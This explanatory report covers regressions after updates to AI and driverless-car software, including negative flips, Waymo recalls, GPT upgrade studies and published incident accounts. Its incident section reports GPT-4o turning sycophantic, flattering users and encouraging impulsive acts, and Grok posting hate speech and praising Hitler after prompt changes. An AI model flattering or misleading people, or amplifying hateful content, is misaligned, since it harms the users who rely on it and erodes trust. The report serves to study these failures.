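When a company runs the same version of its software everywhere, a fault in that version affects every copy. In August 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, prepared a release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

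*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. Every car running the affected software version has the same fault, whereas a recall for badly made brakes may cover thousands of cars of which only a few have a faulty part. The software fault causes a failure only in certain situations, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

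The older feature had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed. As at Cloudflare, an update to one part of the system exposed a weakness in another, and every car had that weakness because the fleet ran the same software.

Copies of the same software can fail in the same way without any update. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reported that both collisions were minor.

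Human drivers make mistakes too, but their mistakes are less closely linked. If two human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging a truck like this one, and their errors are independent, the chance that both misjudge it is 1 in a million. Two cars running the same software will probably make the same prediction if they see the same thing, so if each car also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance that both fail could be close to 1 in 1,000. The average number of collisions is the same in either case, but with shared software, more of them happen together.

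Failures that happen at the same time can also do harm that scattered failures would not. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and stranded passengers. A hundred taxis stopped at once can block a city's roads and overwhelm the staff who have to rescue them. The AI Incident Database's entity page on Baidu attributes the stoppage to a reported system failure, which leaves open whether an update was involved.

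When companies depend on the same supplier, a failure there can also disrupt several of them at once. ThousandEyes listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by Cloudflare's outage. A person who found one company's chatbot unavailable and tried another company's could have seen the same error.

Running different versions side by side offers some protection. During the outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved two of its services back to an earlier version of the proxy, which reduced the damage but didn't remove the problem, because both versions read the same bad file. Running only one version also has an important advantage, because a single repair fixes every copy. Waymo installed its school bus fix in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November without asking any owner to visit a garage.

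### What is peculiar to learned systems

Unwritten assumptions and identical copies cause trouble in all large software. Cloudflare's query could have broken a file of postal codes in much the same way. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. They also estimate that machine learning code may make up 5% or less of a mature machine learning system, and the rest can have the same faults as any other software.

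Entanglement is much more characteristic of learned systems than of ordinary programs. Ordinary programs can be badly tangled, but programmers can divide them into parts with clear boundaries and use standard tools to trace which piece of code uses which. Sculley and colleagues argue that developers can't enforce such boundaries as strictly in a learned system, because its behavior depends on data from the outside world. They also note that tools for tracing which models depend on which data are far less common.

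The reversed reward is a hazard in any system that optimizes, even one that doesn't learn. A route planner with the wrong sign would search for the longest way home. A language model can go wrong in more ways because it can produce almost any text, whereas a route planner can only choose among roads. Correcting the formula afterwards doesn't repair a model that has already learned from the wrong one, so the developers have to train it again or return to an earlier copy.

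Faults specific to learned systems can also take longer to find. An automated test at Cloudflare detected the outage three minutes after the first customer errors. OpenAI first clearly noticed the goblins in November 2025, but connected them to the Nerdy personality only after releasing GPT-5.4, months later.

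## Why does a better model fail on cases its predecessor got right?

Accuracy is an average, so it can rise after an update even though some cases that used to work now fail. These new failures are called negative flips, and cases that change from wrong to right are called positive flips. Suppose a company tests two versions of an email-sorting model on the same 1,000 customer emails. The old version sorts 900 correctly. The new version corrects 50 of the old one's 100 mistakes but gets 30 emails wrong that the old one got right, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

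Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that flip in this way:

NFR = (cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all cases)

In the example, the negative flip rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. The positive flip rate is 5%, and the difference is the 2-point gain in accuracy. The new model makes 80 mistakes, and the gain would be the same whether none or all of them were negative flips. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, about 72 would be negative flips (8% of the 900 cases the old model got right). The real number is usually lower because models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same hard cases.

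Other studies divide by different totals. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measured the share of the old model's right answers that the new model keeps, which is 870 of 900 here, or 96.7%. They also measured the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made, which is 50 of 80, or 62.5%. The second figure is useful when accuracy is close to perfect, because the first can then be close to 100% even if every remaining mistake is new.

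Although the new email model is more accurate, the update leaves the company worse off if breaking a working case does more than 1.67 times (50/30) as much harm as fixing a broken one does good. The harm is often greater than the good, because people and other software have come to rely on the cases that worked.

### Where negative flips come from

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it makes few mistakes on average. Many sets of weights do this about equally well but get different cases wrong. Ordinary training does not specifically favor weights that work on the cases the old model got right.

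Training twice on the same data is enough to cause flips. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, and both depend on a number called the random seed. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of these disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would give an NFR of 5.2%.

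Retraining can also break correct predictions in much simpler models. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to classify people's credit risk. On average, a model retrained on identical data got 5.5% of its predecessor's correct answers wrong. Most of these flips, but not all, were cases on which the models had low confidence. Over repeated trials, the number of cases that had flipped at least once levelled off at about 800, or 40.5% of the test set. Each retraining therefore breaks a somewhat different selection from a large pool of vulnerable cases.

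*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found similar rates in language tasks. The researchers further trained BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Changing only the random seed gave NFRs between 2.32% and 4.17% on four of the tasks. On one of these, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but gave an NFR of 2.82%, about eight times the gain.

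A new architecture, the design of the network, can cause more flips than a new seed. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with ALBERT, the NFR on the same four tasks was between 3.78% and 10.74%. The highest figure comes from a task on which ALBERT was 6.3 points less accurate than BERT, so part of it reflects a worse model. A much more accurate architecture can cause fewer flips than a new seed, because it makes fewer mistakes overall. Yan and colleagues measured an NFR of 6.44% for training the small network ResNet-18 twice, but 4.89% for replacing it with the more accurate ResNet-50.

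New training data helps on average but also causes flips. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of training images per category cut the error rate from 28.58% to 23.65%, with a negative flip rate (NFR) of 3.98%. Doubling the number of categories from 500 to 1,000 raised the error rate on images from the original 500, with an NFR of 8.05% on those images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that extra categories reduce the margin between neighboring ones, so a slight shift in a boundary can change even a confident, correct answer. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs may start to mislabel huskies once it also has to recognize wolves.

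Wrong labels in the new training data can concentrate the new errors on a few characters. Srivastava and colleagues imagined a finance department that uses a character-reading model to check receipts against a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle" spelled with zeros. They trained one model on a small, correctly labeled set of characters and a second on five times as much data, in which 25% of the labels for certain lookalikes, such as the digit 0 and the letter o, were wrong. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, so a fraud check that depended on spotting zeros would have stopped working after the update. Accuracy on the capital letter Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although its labels were correct.

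Checking accuracy separately for each category doesn't always reveal this kind of damage. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues mislabeled some of the comedies in a set of film reviews. At certain levels of mislabeling, the new model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. To find the problem, a tester would have had to check comedies specifically or examine the reviews on which the old and new models disagreed.

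Updating another learned component can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures them for each query when a system replaces its retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model to use.

### Three upgrades of a commercial model

Xu and Wu, whose data showed how unreliable single answers are, mainly wanted to know what average scores miss when a customer moves to a newer model. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. Their 900 questions were 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 hard mathematics problems, and 300 prompts with precise instructions that a program can check. They changed only the model's name in the request and collected 50 answers per question from each model, 135,000 in all.

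When a model's answers to the same question vary, a regression is a fall in the chance of a right answer. Xu and Wu counted a fall only if it was at least 20 percentage points and passed Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. They adjusted the test for the number of questions so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the changes it detected would be false alarms. A fall from 45 right answers out of 50 to 30 would count, but a fall to 38 would not.

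As a further check, they pooled each question's 100 answers from two models, randomly divided them into two groups of 50, and ran the whole procedure again. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of upgrade and test. In at least 95% of these shuffles, not one question counted as changed. The real comparisons gave these results:

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
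|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
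| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score on all three tests, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions on each test. A customer who looked only at averages would have missed this. On every test, including those where the average fell, every upgrade made results reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others.

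The number of regressions also depends on which version a customer is leaving. On the mathematics problems, 15% regressed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 5% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidently, GPT-5.5 solved some problems that both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would not have noticed those failures as regressions.

The drop in instruction-following was mostly due to formatting. The official scoring program has a strict version and a loose one, which ignores certain superficial formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. Someone reading the answers might not have noticed any decline, but software that expects an exact format could have failed. The loose score is an average, so it could have stayed nearly the same even if the new model failed some cases its predecessor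 passed and passed others it failed.

These rates probably overstate what a typical customer would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and rejected popular tests with too few such questions. A business that uses a model for easy, routine work should have fewer regressions. But the pattern appears in more than one company's models. Cacioli found reliable changes in 21% of questions after an update to a small Llama model and 28% after an update to a small Qwen model, compared with 12% to 24% in Xu and Wu's tests.

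### When the model is the judge

Language models increasingly grade the output of other systems. If a new version of the grader judges the same output differently, a product can seem to get better or worse when nobody has changed it. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. Using the same prompts throughout, they compared grades from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with human grades. They counted a regression when the older version matched the human grade for a passage and the newer version did not.

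When the prompt asked for a grade directly, the regression rate ranged from 2.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash) to 28.0% (GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini). The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures fit only a share of all grades. On one of the two test sets, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time and GPT-5 mini 35.6%, so the newer model must have wrongly graded at least 36% of the answers its predecessor had graded correctly. If 28.0% is a share of all grades, that figure rises to nearly half across both sets.

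Yu and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt, which has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of specific questions and then converts the ratings into a grade. This reduced the regression rate for the GPT upgrade to 11.5%. For the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, however, the rate rose from 4.8% to 11.5%, so a more detailed grading scheme does not guarantee fewer regressions.

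To find out why grades changed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' written reasoning in thousands of regressions within the Gemini Flash family. Under the direct prompt, it attributed 31.3% of regressions to the newer version giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. Under the structured prompt, it classified 18.3% as cases where the final grade contradicted sound reasoning. These diagnoses are tentative because Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand. Some disagreements with the human grades may also be reasonable, since the line between a 1 and a 2 is partly subjective.

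### Can anyone predict which cases will break?

If developers could predict which answers were likely to flip from right to wrong, they could send those requests to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They measured flips as a share of the old model's right answers, which gives higher figures than Yan and colleagues' formula. Each update flipped 24.7% to 29.3% of those answers on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. One Mistral update flipped 55.2% of them on a set of hard mathematics problems, even though accuracy there rose by 1.8 percentage points.

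The simplest warning sign is low confidence in the new model's answer. Sheng and Lu tested it by taking one question that had flipped from right to wrong and one that the new model still got right, and checking which had the lower confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, low confidence identified the flipped one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this test used only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and people running a live product usually can't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%, because low confidence is a sign of difficulty and the old model gets many of the difficult questions wrong too.

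Comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same answer often helped for harder mathematics and for writing code. The new model's confidence is less informative for code because a program can look fluent and still fail because of one wrong line. No single measure worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely did better than using the best one.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one update to a Qwen model, choosing those requests by low confidence repaired 40.0% of the flips on school mathematics problems. In an update to a Gemma model, choosing them by comparing the two models' probabilities repaired 29.4% of the flips on programming problems and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. Of the three examples they reported, only the Gemma update showed a clear net gain, and they chose the warning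 sign for each example after seeing the results.

Falling back on the old model gives up any positive flips among the diverted requests, and the company has to keep both models running. If the warning sign comes from comparing the models, both have to process every request. A customer who rents a model can fall back on the old version only until the provider retires it.

### Training a model to keep its predecessor's successes

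Developers can reduce the negative flip rate (NFR) to zero by copying the old model, but then nothing improves. It is hard to keep the old model's right answers without also keeping its mistakes.

One simple method gives more weight in training to examples that the old model got right. Srivastava and colleagues found that this improved both accuracy and compatibility in an image classifier trained on partly mislabeled data, but the classifier often remained less accurate on the mislabeled categories than on the others. Yan and colleagues found that the method reduced the negative flip rate (NFR) from 6.44% to 5.72% on one set of images but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another.

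They had more success with focal distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and the focal version puts extra emphasis on cases that the old model got right. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss for each example:

penalty = (α + β·c) × ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

Here z_new and z_old are the lists of scores that the two models give to the possible answers, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Yan and colleagues got their best results with α = 1 and β = 5, which penalizes a departure from the old model six times as heavily where the old model was right. Setting α to zero, so that the new model imitated the old one only where it was right, worked much less well. They suggest that the new model must be trained on all of the old one's behavior to learn it properly.

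Their other method was to use an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose outputs are averaged. Different training runs make different chance mistakes, and averaging removes many of them. The table compares these methods for the simplest kind of update, in which the developers train the same small network again on the same data:

| Method | NFR | New model's error rate | Weights in the new model |
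|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.44% | 30.29% | 12 million |
| Extra weight on the old model's successes | 5.72% | 29.34% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% | 12 million |
| Ensembles of 16 networks, old and new | 1.70% | 25.98% | 187 million |

The ensemble did best on both measures, but running 16 networks for every request takes about 16 times the computing power. Focal distillation appears to lose little accuracy in this comparison, but it lost much more when the update combined a larger network with more training data. In that case it reduced the NFR from 3.56% to 2.44% but left the new model with an error rate of 27.90% instead of 23.81%. For each case it kept from breaking, it failed to fix more than four that ordinary training would have fixed. This tradeoff would make sense only if broken cases did far more harm than other mistakes.

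In language tasks, distillation reduced flips without this loss of accuracy. Xie and colleagues used it when upgrading from BERT to its larger version and cut the average NFR over seven tasks from 4.57% to 2.91%, while average accuracy rose from 86.06% to 87.33%. The distilled models also trained for longer, which may explain some of the gain. Having five new models vote reduced the NFR less, to 3.63%. When the old and new models were the same size, voting worked better, with an NFR of 1.90% compared with 2.99% for distillation and 4.31% for ordinary training. This fits the idea that ensembles remove chance differences between training runs but not differences between designs.

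A cheaper method mixes the weights of the two models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, calculate each weight of the final model as

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_new

where θ_old and θ_new are the corresponding weights in the old and new models, and α is between 0 and 1. If a weight is 2.0 in the old model and 3.0 in the new one, α = 0.3 gives 2.7. A higher α prevents more flips but eventually sacrifices the new model's improvements.

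This works only if the two models are similar enough that mixtures of them are also good models. Schumann and colleagues therefore started the new model's training from the old model's weights. When they started from the original pretrained model instead, the new model ended up about three times as far from the old one, and mixtures of the two were inaccurate.

They tested the method on text classifiers after adding new training examples. On requests to a voice assistant, it had an NFR of 1.4%, compared with 3.3% for ordinary retraining, and accuracy was unchanged at 83.4%. On questions from bank customers, the NFR fell from 3.0% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed model takes no more compute to run than either original. Because α can be adjusted after training, a developer can respond to complaints about broken cases by moving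 the model closer to the old one within minutes instead of retraining it.

The method did less well when the update added new categories. For news articles, it left the NFR practically unchanged (3.6% compared with 3.5%), probably because the old model's weights contain nothing about a category it has never seen. Averaging several new models before mixing in the old one reduced flips further in most of the tests, but using 16 models takes 16 times as much training. The classifiers were small and trained on at most 1,500 examples, so the results may not carry over to large chatbots.

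Developers can also apply these ideas to updates that aren't meant to change the answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) considers a model that must learn to decline unanswerable questions about images. The risk is that it will start declining questions it used to answer correctly. The method leaves the answering model unchanged, adds only the option to abstain, and sets the threshold for abstaining based on how many correct answers would be lost on a separate set of test images.

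### Regressions in security

A new model can keep all its predecessor's right answers and still be easier to attack. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail, such as a photo with changes too small for a person to notice. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) define a robustness negative flip as a case in which no permitted alteration fools the old model but at least one fools the new model. The rate of these flips is again a share of all test cases.

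Researchers compared seven published image classifiers designed to resist attacks that slightly alter an image. An attacker could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Replacing a model with a more robust one reduced the number of successful attacks overall, but some images that had been safe became vulnerable. Very few of these were also ordinary negative flips, meaning images that the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong without any attack. A test on unaltered images would therefore have missed nearly all of these regressions.

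Measuring regressions in robustness to attacks is harder than counting wrong answers, because the tester has to search for attacks on each model separately. The tester may count a regression that never happened if the search misses an attack that would have fooled the old model, and will overlook a real regression if it misses an attack that would have fooled the new one.

Angioni and colleagues extended focal distillation to reduce both kinds of flip. Their method trains the new model on images altered to fool it, and penalizes departures from the old model on the altered images that the old model classified correctly. It can also start from an existing, more robust model and train the new model to match that one on every image, while using the old model only for the cases it handled well. In their experiments, this gave a better balance of accuracy, robustness and flips than focal distillation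 alone. However, training takes more computation because each image must be altered anew every time it is used, and the method protects only against the kind of alteration the developers chose to train against.

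## What went wrong when updates damaged chatbots and coding assistants?

Most of what outsiders know about failures in live AI products comes from reports that the companies publish. Between May 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic explained nine updates that had made their chatbots or coding assistants worse. Only one changed a model's weights, while the other eight changed prompts, settings, the harness or serving code.

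### The version of ChatGPT that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI's developers test many small adjustments to training separately and then combine them into one model. The adjustments in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

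An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward from users' clicks scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the clicks have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's overall advantage is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

With w = 0.15, the frank answer still scores 0.4 points higher. A second change equivalent to adding another 0.15 to w would also pass if developers tested it alone. With both changes, w is effectively 0.3, so the frank answer falls 0.2 points behind and training starts to favor flattery.

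Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But one of the measures in A/B tests was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just used to train the model, so the test was a poor check on whether that training had done harm. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

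Experienced OpenAI staff talk with each new model before release, and a few of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the A/B test over their impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the test results look good. In September 2026 it withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

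By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first post on the incident, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version in the five days it was available.

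OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin". Three days after it appeared, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which Willison welcomed in a note with the same title (Willison, 2025).

### Grok and the instructions that came back

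In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. In a statement, xAI blamed an unauthorized 14 May edit to the system prompt, which instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

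In July, the cause involved two changes. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a public instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that runs before Grok sees a post, which brought back instructions that xAI had retired. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes when nobody had asked for anything of the kind.

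Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company's engineers used ablation, removing parts of the prompt to see which ones produced the behavior, and blamed three of the retired instructions. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Copying the tone of a friendly conversation is harmless, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to write more hate speech.

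The old instructions were a dormant fault, much like the obsolete code at Knight Capital. xAI removed them and reorganized the system. But the weekend's edit had pushed Grok in a similar direction a few days earlier. Without figures from the ablations, outsiders can't tell how much that edit contributed.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI's engineers had noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after they knew. The company's first statement, which appears in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), thanked X's millions of users for helping it to identify problems quickly. Because Grok's replies are public, thousands of people could see the same offensive post within minutes, whereas a bad answer in a private chat usually has one reader.

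### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, Anthropic introduced three faults into the systems that run Claude. One was rewritten token-selection code that exposed a compiler bug, and the other two were unrelated.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. These requests got worse answers. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, and many more requests went to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

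A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who made 50 requests would have a 33% chance of at least one going wrong (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The chances were not independent, however, because a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. As a result, fewer users were affected, but those who were had a much worse experience. One user could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing unusual.

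On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and a speed optimization sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers rolled back the rewritten code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after Opus 3 users reported similar problems. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. They also stopped using the faulty shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, after discovering that the exact method was no longer as slow as before.

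Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks on such changes and tries them on a small group first. These checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If one wrong token spoils a line of code and the model then fixes the line, a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a success. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback.

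Anthropic's public notices changed as it learned more. In an early notice, which Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the company attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to a new version of its serving software. Willison thought this notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found and resolved two separate bugs. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. The full report, published on 17 September, described three bugs.

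### Three changes to Claude Code

Half a year later, Anthropic explained another decline, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code. This decline also had three causes, all in the product around the model.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to some users to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. The drop in quality was small, as the tests had shown, but Anthropic had misjudged how much its customers would mind.

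The change on 26 March was meant to save money for people returning to an old session. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. A cache lowers the cost by storing what the model has already processed. The cache expires after a period without activity, and the next message then costs more because the model must process the conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, in which one message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

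To save users money, Anthropic updated the harness to remove Claude's old reasoning from the conversation once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the harness keep removing reasoning at every later turn. Claude could still see what it had done but had less and less record of why, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the harness removed even the reasoning behind the current step. Anthropic believes the bug also kept the cache from working, which probably raised customers' costs and would explain why some used up their allowances unusually fast.

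This bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated changes also hid it: an internal experiment, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. When they later ran their automated reviewer on the faulty code, it found the bug using Opus 4.7 with access to the related code, but missed it using Opus 4.6.

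Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in those than in new ones.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To offset this, the company added a line to the prompt that limited final answers to 100 words and text between tool uses to 25 words. Several weeks of tests had found no regressions. But after more complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

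A drop of that size is easy to miss. If an unchanged model succeeds on about 70% of the 500 programming tasks in a test, chance alone will typically make its scores on two runs differ by 2 or 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 3 points, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, testers would need roughly 3,700 independent tasks for each version of the prompt.

The same arithmetic is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's finding. Anyone who runs many evaluations will see a few scores drop by chance, and the company hasn't said which evaluation fell or by how much. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same drop appeared in two models, but the evidence against the prompt line is still weaker than the evidence against the caching bug, where engineers could point to the faulty code.

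### Why it looked like a general decline

The three changes affected different people at different times. A programmer who started a new session for every task and had set the reasoning effort to high herself would have noticed nothing until 16 April. For a colleague who kept the default settings and left sessions open overnight, Claude Code would have become less thorough on 4 March and forgetful on 26 March, improved between 7 and 10 April, and got worse again on 16 April. The two would have disagreed about when the trouble began, what it looked like and whether it was real.

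Anthropic's engineers had many such conflicting reports, and averaging over all users would have blurred the dates on which each problem began and ended. The last of the three changes was also released on the same day as a new model, which users could easily have blamed by mistake. None of the changes affected the programming interface that outside developers use, so anyone who checked the older models through it would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the interface was unaffected, but this did not help people whose coding agent had got worse. Some of them told *Fortune* that the company's first response made them feel "gaslit".

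Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, audited 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool uses, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to making changes straight away. One would expect this if Claude was reasoning less or losing its reasoning, though Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything in the audit.

### Codex and the limits of an investigation

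OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and found no single large fault. The complaints had grown after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, although neither the company's main statistics nor its staff's experience showed a decline. For a week in October, a group of engineers worked only on proposing and testing possible causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) lists their findings.

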